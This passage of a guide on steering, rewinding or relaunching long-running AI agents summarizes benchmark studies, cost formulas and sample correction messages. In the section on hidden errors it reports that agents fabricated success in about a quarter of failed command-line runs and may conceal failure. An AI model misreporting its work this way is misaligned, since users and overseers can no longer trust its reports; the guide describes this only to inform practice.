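- **Retraction:** the first request contains an extra condition, and the message removes it.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the altered requests and the messages, and researchers checked them by hand. The researchers let an agent work on the altered request until it finished, and counted its actions. Then they replayed those actions up to a set point, 60% of the way through by default, inserted the message, and let the agent continue. The website stayed as the agent had left it at that point, with its searches run and its forms filled in.

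The table shows how many of the 165 tasks each model solved, judged by what the user wanted in the end. All six models date from 2025.

| Model | Addition, no message | Addition, message | Revision, no message | Revision, message | Retraction, no message | Retraction, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 4 | 89 | 50 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 7 | 68 | 43 | 64 |
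| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 8 | 61 | 29 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 3 | 43 | 27 | 49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 14 | 44 | 1 | 43 | 33 | 47 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 4 | 29 | 21 | 32 |

(The captions of two of the paper's tables swap the labels for rescued and spoiled runs, which would make the messages look harmful. The main text and the graphs support the reading used here.)

When a message added a requirement during the run, Opus 4.5 solved 91 tasks, compared with 22 without the message. It solved 70 tasks only with the message and one only without it. Messages that corrected a mistake helped even more, because an agent that never learns that a date is wrong can hardly find the right answer.

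Retractions helped least, largely because agents often succeeded without them. Zou and colleagues intended every message to be necessary, but Opus 4.5 solved 50 tasks with the extra condition still in place, so many of those conditions evidently didn't change the answer. After a retraction, Opus 4.5 also failed six of these 50 tasks, and Mistral Large 3 failed ten of the 21 it had solved without one. Some of those runs may have failed by chance, since the agent chose its remaining actions afresh after the message.

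Agents that recovered usually did so quickly. After a requirement was added, Opus 4.5 solved about 50% of the tasks within ten more actions and 55% within thirty. These tasks were short, so the ten-action figure is a poor guide for a run of several hours. But an agent that shows no sign of using a correction after a reasonable stretch of work probably won't use it later.

It is uncertain how much work the corrections add. Zou and colleagues report that an added requirement barely changed the average number of actions, but they don't make clear whether the totals for corrected runs include the actions taken before the message.

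### Later messages and repeated messages

The researchers also sent the message 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through. Opus 4.5 did best with the latest message (57%) and worst with the earliest (47%). Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with later messages, falling from 47% with the earliest to 42% with the latest. The researchers conclude that large models make good use of earlier progress, while smaller ones get distracted by outdated work.

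That conclusion needs better data. Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 have identical results on every website at three of the four points, and so do Qwen3 and Mistral at one point. These matches are almost certainly copying errors. The results for the two Claude models without duplicated rows differ in direction, and neither shows the steep loss of value that Gulati and colleagues found when facts about the goal arrived late.

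In another test, the first request had several faults, and up to three follow-up messages corrected them. Opus 4.5 solved 5% of the tasks with no follow-up message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek did slightly worse with three messages than with two. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

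Opus 4.5 did worse when it needed three messages (42%) than when it needed one (55%). The starting requests were different, so this is only weak evidence that corrections are harder to follow when they are spread across messages. The researchers didn't try sending all three corrections in one message.

The agents also never received the full, correct request at launch. Opus 4.5 failed 74 tasks even with the added requirement, and we can't tell how many of those it would have failed with a complete brief. The study therefore shows that correcting an agent is far better than saying nothing, but not whether it is better or worse than briefing the agent fully at the start.

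### When an agent accepts a change but keeps the old work

In the paper's example of a failure, the agent's task was to compare the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. It opened the map's directions page, filled in the starting point and clicked "Go". Then the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, another place in the city.

In the failed run, the agent could mention the new starting point but left the old one in the "From" field. The map therefore still showed the old route, and the agent reported a difference between two route times that no longer answered the question. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate both routes before answering.

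The agent in the failed run had the right information in its context, but it kept a result that depended on the old information. Zou and colleagues call this a stale state. It is hard to notice because the agent's reply can sound as if the agent has understood.

This could happen in many more places in a sales report than in a map with one form. After learning the date rule, the agent might recalculate the regional totals and change the heading to "Sales by invoice date", but leave an old chart on page three and the sentence on page four about a dip in Spain. The more an agent has finished, the more places the user has to name or check.

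### Interrupting a model in the middle of its reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) tested what happens when a message arrives during that reasoning. The models solved mathematics and programming problems without tools. The researchers interrupted them after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the reasoning, in one of three ways.

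| Interruption | Typical failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | Reasoning leakage | Continues to reason inside its answer, which can become up to ten times as long |
| Answer faster | Panic | Abandons its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer |
| The problem has changed | Self-doubt | Questions whether the update is right and goes back to the original problem |

When asked to hurry, models did well on easy problems, but panic lowered their accuracy by up to 30% on harder ones. Updates could lower accuracy more, by up to 60% when they came late. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates.

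In one problem, a jury scores bands from 0 to *y*, and the update changes the range to 1 to *y*. The researchers had told the models in advance to expect updates, but one model reread the problem, noticed that it still gave the old range, and went back and forth between the two.

Adding a short note after the update removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder set and in programming. The note was written as if the model were saying that the update came from the user and that the reasoning had to change. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the exact wording probably doesn't matter.

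With this addition, the models usually needed less reasoning to take in the update than to start the problem again. GPT-OSS, one of the models, never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning on the programming problems, even when the update came late.

Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, because the companies behind closed models don't let outsiders insert text into their models' reasoning. The main tests used fairly small models. Harnesses like GitHub's also add messages between requests rather than in the middle of the model's reasoning. The percentages therefore don't apply to current agents, but two of the failures suggest simple precautions. The user can say that a correction replaces the earlier instruction, so that the agent doesn't have to decide which to follow. The user can also tell an agent what to leave out instead of telling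 it to hurry.

### What users of one agent saw

In *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), Cognition describes a similar weakness in ordinary use of its agent, Devin. The company says Devin handled clear upfront requirements well, but usually did worse when users kept telling it more after it had started. Cognition contrasts this with junior engineers, whom a colleague can coach through a problem step by step.

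The company gives no figures for this and doesn't separate steering from messages sent between turns. But the observation deserves some weight, because the company was criticizing its own product and its customers had by then accepted hundreds of thousands of Devin's code changes.

Cognition's claim can be true even though messages in InterruptBench rescued far more runs than they spoiled. InterruptBench compares a correction with no correction, while Cognition seems to be comparing a task explained bit by bit with one explained at the start.

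Devin has changed since November 2025, and the models behind such agents have improved, but SWE-INTERACT found the same weakness in newer models. UserSWE showed that later messages can still help a great deal. A user who discovers a mistake should therefore send the correction, but shouldn't launch with a sparse brief expecting to fix it during the run.

### How to word a correction

VS Code's guide advises users to look at the run before writing anything. They should find the earliest point where the work went wrong, separate what is still correct from what isn't, and check whether the agent has changed anything outside its own files. Prompts such as "try again" and "fix it" don't tell the agent what to do differently.

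A correction that affects finished work should then cover four things:

1. *What has changed*, stated as a fact or rule.
2. *What it replaces*, so that the agent doesn't have to choose between two instructions.
3. *Which finished work it affects*, and which work is still good.
4. *What to check again*, preferably against something the agent can't get right by accident.

Without the third point, the agent may leave old results in place, as in the route-planning example, or throw away good ones. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* includes the words "no need to restart" in its sample message because an agent might otherwise discard completed work.

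Here is a poor correction to the sales report, sent an hour into the run:

> These numbers are wrong, you need to use the invoice date. Please hurry, the board meets tomorrow.

The agent can't tell which numbers the director means. It might update one table and leave the charts unchanged, or download every invoice again. The request to hurry gives it a reason to skip the checks that would reveal the difference.

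A better correction to the same run would be:

> Count sales by invoice date, not the signing date you have used so far. The invoices you downloaded, the exchange rates and the list of customers by region are still correct, so keep them. Recalculate the regional totals, then redo the charts and every sentence that describes or explains a change, because some of those changes may have disappeared. The totals before refunds should add up to the billing system's €3.6 million. Remove any customers' names, which board papers must not contain. First tell me in two or three lines what you will redo, then carry on without waiting for me.

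The €3.6 million figure is a useful check because the total by signing date was €4.1 million. An agent that changes only the heading will still report €4.1 million.

Asking for a restatement lets the director catch a misunderstanding within a minute. Without the instruction to "carry on without waiting", the agent might restate the task, end its turn and stop for the night. If the correction would lead to hours of new work, it can be worth making the agent wait for approval. A good restatement doesn't prove that the agent will do the work, so the director should also check page four when the report arrives.

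GitHub recommends short steering messages because long, complex ones may confuse the agent. It also warns that sending several in quick succession can lower the quality of the turn. The correction above is about 110 words, which may be longer than GitHub intends. But GitHub publishes no measurements on length, and the failure in the map example came from an update that the agent applied too narrowly. It seems better to name the affected work and cut everything else, such as how the mistake happened.

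The warning about frequent messages is a good reason to combine corrections. When the director finds the wrong date rule, it makes sense to read the draft for two more minutes so the same message can also cover the customers' names. But a correction that affects most of the work shouldn't wait an hour in case something else turns up.

Small corrections need much less explanation. For example, "Use 'Iberia' instead of 'Spain and Portugal' in the headings" already includes the new term, the term it replaces and where to make the change.

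When an agent understands the task but keeps repeating an action that fails, more instructions about the goal won't help. VS Code's example tells the agent not to rerun the same command, to work out which of its assumptions the error disproves, and to propose two other options before acting.

A correction can also get lost later, because it is one message in a long history and compaction may shorten it or leave it out. The original brief may still contain the old rule. OpenAI suggests having Codex record each decision and why it matters in notes outside the conversation. The director could ask the agent to add the new date rule to such a file, or correct the brief itself if the agent rereads it from a file.

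After several corrections, the agent should check the earlier requirements again as well as the latest one. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests agents by introducing requirements in stages and still checking all the earlier ones after each stage. A user can ask for the full acceptance check at the end, since a change to the date rule might bring back a customer's name that the agent had already removed.

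### When steering is clearly the right choice

Steering is right when something changes after launch. If an agent reads the refunds file at ten and finance replaces it at two, the brief written that morning could not have mentioned the change. The agent may never notice it, because it has no reason to open the file again.

*SWE-Shift* (2026), a test for coding agents, covers twelve kinds of such changes, with ten scenarios for each. They include edits by the user or a colleague, changes to the interfaces a program depends on, and revised goals. Each change can make previously correct work wrong, but always leaves some way to finish the task. The director can treat the new refunds file as the same kind of change and tell the agent, "Finance replaced the refunds file at 14:00. Read it again and recalculate everything you took from the old version. Nothing else has changed."

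Correcting the agent mid-run is also appropriate for a small error that the user catches early, before much work depends on it. This is a good reason to check the first meaningful result of a long run, as VS Code's guide recommends, even if the user then leaves the agent alone for hours.

A user may also learn the answer to a question that the brief listed as open. If the agent has been doing other work in the meantime, it has nothing to undo, so a single sentence giving the answer is enough.

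An extra request, such as the page on returns, can wait in the queue until the current turn ends. Steering the agent toward it now would interrupt a half-finished section.

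## Choosing between correction and relaunch

Some corrections fail. Suppose the sales director has told the agent twice to count sales by invoice date, and the latest draft still explains a dip in Spanish sales that isn't in the corrected figures. The director could write a third correction, go back to an earlier point in the session, or launch a new run from a better brief.

### What each option keeps

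Anthropic's April guide to Claude Code describes four main options at the end of a turn, from keeping everything to keeping almost nothing:

| Option | What happens to the conversation | What happens to the files |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | All of it stays | They stay as they are |
| Compact | A summary replaces the history | They stay as they are |
| Rewind | Everything after the chosen point goes | The user can restore earlier versions or keep the current ones |
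| Start afresh | Only what the user puts in the new brief remains | They stay as they are, unless the user restores them |

None of these options changes anything in outside systems. If the agent has emailed a draft to a regional manager, the manager will still have it after a rewind. A new session doesn't clean up the files either, so the new agent may open the old agent's wrong draft and build on it.

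Anthropic often prefers rewinding a conversation to correcting it. In its example, Claude reads five files and then tries an approach that doesn't work. The user may do better to go back to the point just after Claude read the files, and tell it which approach to avoid and why, than to write "that didn't work, try X instead". Rewinding keeps what Claude read in the conversation and removes the failed attempt.

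Anthropic recommends compacting when the work is going well but old debugging or exploration fills the session. Compacting works poorly for correcting a misunderstanding, because the model that misunderstood also writes the summary and may record its mistake as fact. Starting again takes more effort, but it lets the user decide what the new agent will know.

### Where a rewind falls short

Claude Code creates a checkpoint whenever the user sends a prompt, and its rewind menu lists those prompts, according to Anthropic's documentation on checkpoints. A four-hour run from a single brief may therefore have only one point to return to, the launch. The user could create more checkpoints by splitting the job into turns, for example by asking the agent to download and check the invoices and then stop, but somebody would have to be there to start the next turn.

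Restoring files covers only the changes Claude made with its file-editing tools. It generally doesn't reverse:

- changes from commands, such as a script that rewrites or deletes files
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts
- edits by the user or by another session
- changes to files that are links to other files

If the agent drew its charts by running a script, a rewind could restore the old text but leave the new charts in place. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to use version control, such as Git, for permanent history. A user can ask the agent to commit its work to Git after each stage, which adds points to return to and also records changes made by commands.

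### Why a fresh start can win

After a failed correction, the conversation still contains the wrong attempt and the reasoning behind it, and the longer history is harder for the model to use. A new agent starts without that history and gets what the user has since learned at the beginning, rather than after hours of earlier work.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) puts the argument in mathematical form. Suppose an agent with a clean context succeeds with probability *a*, and an agent with a failed attempt in its context succeeds with a lower probability *b*. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is then:

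- with a clean restart each time: 1 − (1 − *a*)^*K*
- with earlier failures left in the context: 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)^(*K* − 1)

With the paper's values for a coding benchmark (*a* = 0.761, *b* = 0.113 and three attempts), these come to about 99% and 81%. But the advantage follows from the assumption that *b* is lower than *a*. The formula also treats clean attempts as independent, so it overstates the benefit for tasks that an agent always fails.

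Anthropic's best-practices page advises users to clear the session after two failed corrections on the same issue and write a better first prompt that includes what they learned. It says this "almost always outperforms" a long session with accumulated corrections, but gives no data. *Best practices for coding with agents* (Robinson, 2026) similarly suggests that users of the coding tool Cursor revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which it says is "often faster than fixing an in-progress agent".

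Older research gives some support for the number two. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) found that most models lost 60 to 80% of their ability to fix their own code within two or three attempts. Some of that decline would happen anyway, because models fix the easy faults first, leaving the hard ones. The study also used short programming exercises, so for long runs two is a sensible rule of thumb, not a measured limit.

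Sometimes the agent doesn't act on a correction. In *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents that received course corrections, this was the most common reason agents failed to recover, at 37%. Repeating an ignored instruction in the same conversation doesn't seem promising.

### What a relaunch can lose

A relaunch discards good work along with the bad. Wu and colleagues, who studied models interrupted during their reasoning, call restarting from scratch inefficient because it loses important partial context. The new run has to redo the good work and can fail in a new way.

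Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, compared the options directly. Their benchmark, MettleBench, has 82 engineering assignments with 5 to 12 requirements each. When an agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement it hadn't met. The agent then followed one of three strategies:

- **Continue:** It kept everything and tried to fix the problem.
- **Restart:** It began again with the original files, an empty conversation and a log of its earlier failures.
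- **Rewind:** It could return to an earlier point of its choice, with files and conversation both restored, and leave itself a note about what had gone wrong.

A run ended when the agent succeeded or failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark and model | Continue | Restart | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 78.0 | 87.8 |
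| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7 | 43.1 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 83.1 |

Restarting beat continuing on MettleBench but lost to it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Zhuang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Many MettleBench tasks involve steps that ordinary tools can't undo, such as rewriting a project's history, so getting the original files back may help more there. The difference on Terminal-Bench is also only seven tasks. Since the runs had no limit on time or tokens, these results don't show which strategy uses the least time or the fewest tokens.

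One task shows how restarting can do worse than continuing or rewinding. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomy files and then build a catalogue, without changing six deliberately broken test files. The agent that continued repaired the library, but it built the catalogue with a wrong setting that overwrote the broken files, and it couldn't recreate them exactly. It met nine of the ten requirements. The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost the repaired library. It made 26 attempts, failed in several different ways, and ended up meeting eight requirements. The agent that rewound went back to just before it built the catalogue, kept the repair, and met all ten.

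### What should carry over

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the rewind to see which ones mattered. All of these results are for GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| What happened when the agent went back | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation restored, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files restored, conversation kept, with a note | 65.9% |
| No rewind available (continue) | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation restored, no note | 51.2% |
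| Conversation restored, files kept, with a note | 43.9% |

Two of the partial rewinds did worse than not rewinding. If the conversation is rewound but the files aren't, the agent has a false picture of its workspace. If the agent is rewound without a note, it can make the same mistake again. Claude Code lets users restore the conversation and keep the current files. Users who do this should tell the agent what has changed in the files since the point they restored.

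A restart can also benefit from the earlier run's work if the agent is free to reject it. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor coding agents and stop runs that seemed likely to fail. The agent then started again, either from scratch or with the option to inspect and apply the stopped run's code changes.

The published percentages imply that the monitor, at its most aggressive setting, stopped 194 of 500 Qwen3.6-27B runs, 80 of which would have succeeded if left alone. Restarting from scratch turned about 23 failing runs into successes but made about 22 fail that would have succeeded, so the total number of successes barely changed. When the new run could use the stopped run's changes, restarting turned about 33 failing runs into successes and made only 7 fail that would have succeeded, though it used more tokens.

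Wang and colleagues also tested a method in which a stronger model sent the agent corrections during the run. This raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. A user who knows exactly what is wrong should do better than a model looking for typical mistakes.

The researchers chose not to give the new run a written summary because they noticed that long summaries made it stick to the old reasoning. They publish no figures for this, and notes clearly helped in Zhuang's experiment. The difference may be due to content, since a note can list what failed and what to try instead without repeating the argument that led to the mistake.

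### When the user changes the task

The experiments so far concern agents that made mistakes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, tested what to do when the user changes the request partway, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The agent, built on the older model DeepSeek-V3, had usually already done something that conflicted with the change, such as sending an email. It could carry on with the new instruction, go back to the first conflicting action, or undo what it could and start again. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5:

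| Change to the request | Carry on | Go back to the conflict | Start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds something | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.34 |
| Narrows it | 1.92 | 2.72 | 2.93 |
| Replaces part of it | 2.72 | 2.93 | 3.08 |
| Cancels part of it | 2.80 | 2.94 | 3.46 |
| Changes the priorities | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

Each score averages about 29 runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But continuing the run worked well enough when the user added to the request and clearly worked badly when the user narrowed it, because work the agent had already finished could break the new limit.

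Starting again discarded 11.4 finished actions per run, compared with 0.8 for going back to the conflict. But it used the fewest tokens of the three approaches (117,000, against about 137,000 for each of the others), perhaps because the agent no longer had to reread a long history. The number of discarded actions is therefore a poor measure of how many tokens a restart uses. Agents that knew about the change from the beginning scored 3.79 on average, and those that started again scored 3.17, so a restart after real side effects isn't as good as a correct first launch.

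None of these experiments had a person study a failed run and rewrite the brief, so they may understate what a relaunch can achieve.

### A rule for the decision

Let *W* be the cost of correcting and finishing the current run, *p* the chance that this succeeds, and *R* the expected cost of a relaunch through to success. If the user relaunches after a failed correction, the expected costs are:

- correct first: *W* + (1 − *p*)*R*
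- relaunch now: *R*

Correcting is cheaper when *W* + (1 − *p*)*R* < *R*, which simplifies to:

*W* < *pR*

For example, if *W* is 2 hours and *R* is 5, the correction is worth trying when its chance of success is above 2/5. If good notes cut *R* to 3 hours, the break-even point rises to 2/3. Notes make a relaunch more attractive, but also limit the loss if the user tries a correction first and it fails.

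*R* has to include the chance that the new run also fails. If each launch takes 3 hours and has an independent 60% chance of success, *R* is 3 / 0.6 = 5 hours. If the agent always fails the task, *R* is infinite, and the user needs a smaller task, another model or a person. The hours should also be weighted by their value, because an hour of the director's reading is usually worth far more than an hour of the agent's work overnight.

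### Why past spending drops out

The rule leaves out the three hours already spent on a run because the user can't recover them with either option. They matter only if the run produced something useful in that time, which makes *W* smaller than *R*.

Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, derived a related condition for electricity use. In their model, restarting takes less energy per successful task when:

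*S* < (*r* − 1)*E* + *r*Δ

*S* is the energy used so far, *E* is the energy a complete new attempt would use, and *r* is the success rate of restarting divided by that of continuing. Δ is the energy that continuing uses beyond what the unfinished part should need. If both options succeed equally often, *r* is 1 and the condition becomes *S* < Δ. *S* is in the condition mainly as a measure of the work that a restart has to repeat.

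An experiment compared restarting with continuing after one model or tool call was made to fail temporarily in each run. With Qwen3 30B, restarting after an early failure used 22% less energy per success than continuing, because there was little to repeat. After late failures, continuing used 24% less. Going back to the start of the interrupted turn was the best single policy, on average within 6.5% of the option that used the least energy. The experiment tested temporary errors rather than misunderstandings, and its tasks took at most 31 calls, but the same reasoning applies to longer runs.

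### Early checks, hidden errors and lasting effects

The rule assumes that a failed correction costs as much as a successful one. Often the user can notice the failure sooner. If that takes *F* hours, correcting costs *pW* + (1 − *p*)(*F* + *R*), and it is worth trying when:

*p* > *F* / (*R* + *F* − *W*)

With *W* = 2, *R* = 5 and *F* = 0.5, the break-even chance falls from 0.4 to 0.14. A doubtful correction can therefore be reasonable if the user checks it after half an hour, but a poor choice if nobody checks it until morning.

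Unnoticed errors favor relaunching. A corrected run can contain leftovers from before the correction, and an agent that can't recover may hide the fact. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 command-line runs by models from 2025 and found fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs. If correcting adds a chance *h* of an unnoticed error that would cause a loss of *U*, the rule becomes *W* + *hU* < *pR*.

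Suppose an agent has merged some customer records wrongly. Correcting it would take 1 hour and have a 90% chance of working (*p* = 0.9), while a relaunch would take 3 hours. The simple rule favours correcting, because 1 is less than 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. But if correcting adds a 10% chance of a hidden error that would take 20 hours to repair, the left side rises to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and restoring the records and relaunching is better.

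The comparison between correction and relaunch should include any harm that each option could still cause. For example, a new agent that doesn't know about the first one's emails may send them again. Harm the agent has already done, like past spending, shouldn't affect the choice, and neither should repairs that both options require.

### Signs for each choice

Nobody can calculate *p* precisely, but some signs suggest whether it is high or low:

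| Sign | Usually best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The work is sound except for one wrong value or rule | Correct | The agent can keep most of the work, and the user can name what to redo |
| The user wants something extra | Continue | Finished work stays valid |
| The work is right, but old debugging fills the session | Compact | The history is the only problem |
| The agent read the right material, then chose a bad approach | Rewind | The reading is worth keeping |
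| The agent misunderstood the goal or the reader | Relaunch | Most choices followed from the mistake |
| The same error returns after two corrections | Rewind or relaunch | A third correction has little chance |
| The user can't tell which parts are still correct | Relaunch | Checking everything may take longer than redoing it |
| A tool is broken or a permission is missing | Fix that, then continue | A new run would meet the same obstacle |

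An error alone is not a reason to relaunch. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. The most wasteful failures were runs in which the agent kept repairing the wrong problem. These runs made up 24% of failures but 39% of the steps taken after recovery had become hopeless. If each repair looks plausible but the result never improves, the diagnosis is probably wrong.

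In the same study's failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign appeared only around step 16. A user who rewinds to just before that sign may therefore keep the error that caused it.

### Three cases

The figures below are illustrative, in hours, except that the last *p* comes from an experiment:

| | Wrong date rule | Wrong kind of report | Same failed fix |
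|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and finish (*W*) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success (*p*) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Relaunch (*R*) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| *pR* | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| **Cheaper choice** | **Correct** | **Relaunch** | **Relaunch** |

In the first case, the director has just noticed that the sales report uses signing dates. The invoices, exchange rates and regions are all correct, so one precise message should be enough. A correction is the better choice if its chance of working is above the break-even point of 0.25. After two failed corrections, the director might well put the chance below that, and relaunching would then be better.

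In the second case, the agent has written forty pages of tables for regional managers instead of five pages for the board. Cutting down the forty pages would leave a report with the wrong structure and emphasis. The regional totals are correct, though, and because the new run can reuse them, a relaunch takes only 3 hours.

In the third case, the agent working on the invoice search has tried four versions of the same database index, and searches still take five seconds. Zhuang and colleagues tested 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times. They asked the agent to try a different approach. Continuing rescued 4 of the runs, which gives *p* = 0.08, and rewinding rescued 15. The developer can time a new attempt within 15 minutes, which lowers the break-even chance to about 0.09, so a fifth attempt at best roughly breaks even. It is worthwhile only if the developer has something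 new to tell the agent.

### How to relaunch

The developer decides to relaunch the work on the invoice search. These steps come before and during the new launch:

1. **Stop the old run safely.** If the agent is about to do damage, interrupt it at once. Otherwise, let it finish the edit it is making. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, waiting until the edits had settled reduced the share of good runs that the restart spoiled from 18.8% to 8.8%. Also look for anything the agent started that is still running, such as a test server or a subagent.

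2. **Inspect the side effects.** Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, which make a useful checklist. Reading a file changes nothing. The developer can delete a file that the agent created. An email needs a follow-up message. If the agent deleted the only copy of something, the new brief has to take the loss into account.

3. **Save the verified findings.** Separate what somebody has checked from what the old agent merely believed, and record what failed. Claude Code can summarize part of a session as a handoff message, but the user should check it for the mistake that ruined the run. Keep a copy of the old changes somewhere the new agent won't mistake them for approved work.

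4. **Restore the workspace.** Return the code to the last good commit in Git and rebuild the test database. A rewind alone may miss changes that the agent made with commands. Then run the existing tests to make sure the starting point works.

5. **Repair the brief.** Change the sentence that caused the problem instead of adding a correction at the end, so that the new agent doesn't get two conflicting instructions. Remove clues that turned out to be wrong. If the old run showed that the March release didn't slow the search, the brief shouldn't mention March.

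6. **Launch in a new session.** Check the first result that would reveal the old mistake. Keep the old session until the new run has passed that point, in case it contains a detail that the notes left out.

The developer's handoff note could be:

> An earlier run didn't reach the target. I have checked that the database finds the matching invoices in 0.3 seconds and that most of the remaining time is spent loading the items on each invoice separately. Four versions of an index on customer names left searches at about five seconds, so don't try another. The earlier agent also thought sorting was slow, but I haven't checked that. Its code is in the Git branch `old-attempt`. Use anything there that helps, but test it first.

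The note gives the new agent a better starting point without prescribing a solution. The time it takes to write, perhaps ten minutes, is part of *R*, and the note could save the new agent from repeating an hour of measurements.

After a purely technical failure, the user can skip most of these steps. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes runs of many hours in which the agent program sometimes crashed or froze. A supervising program restarted it after an unexpected exit or more than 30 minutes of inactivity. The restart left the workspace unchanged, and the new conversation began with the original instructions and a request to work out the current situation from the files. Restarting this way is enough if the brief and the work were sound. If the brief caused the failure, relaunching with the same brief will probably cause it again.
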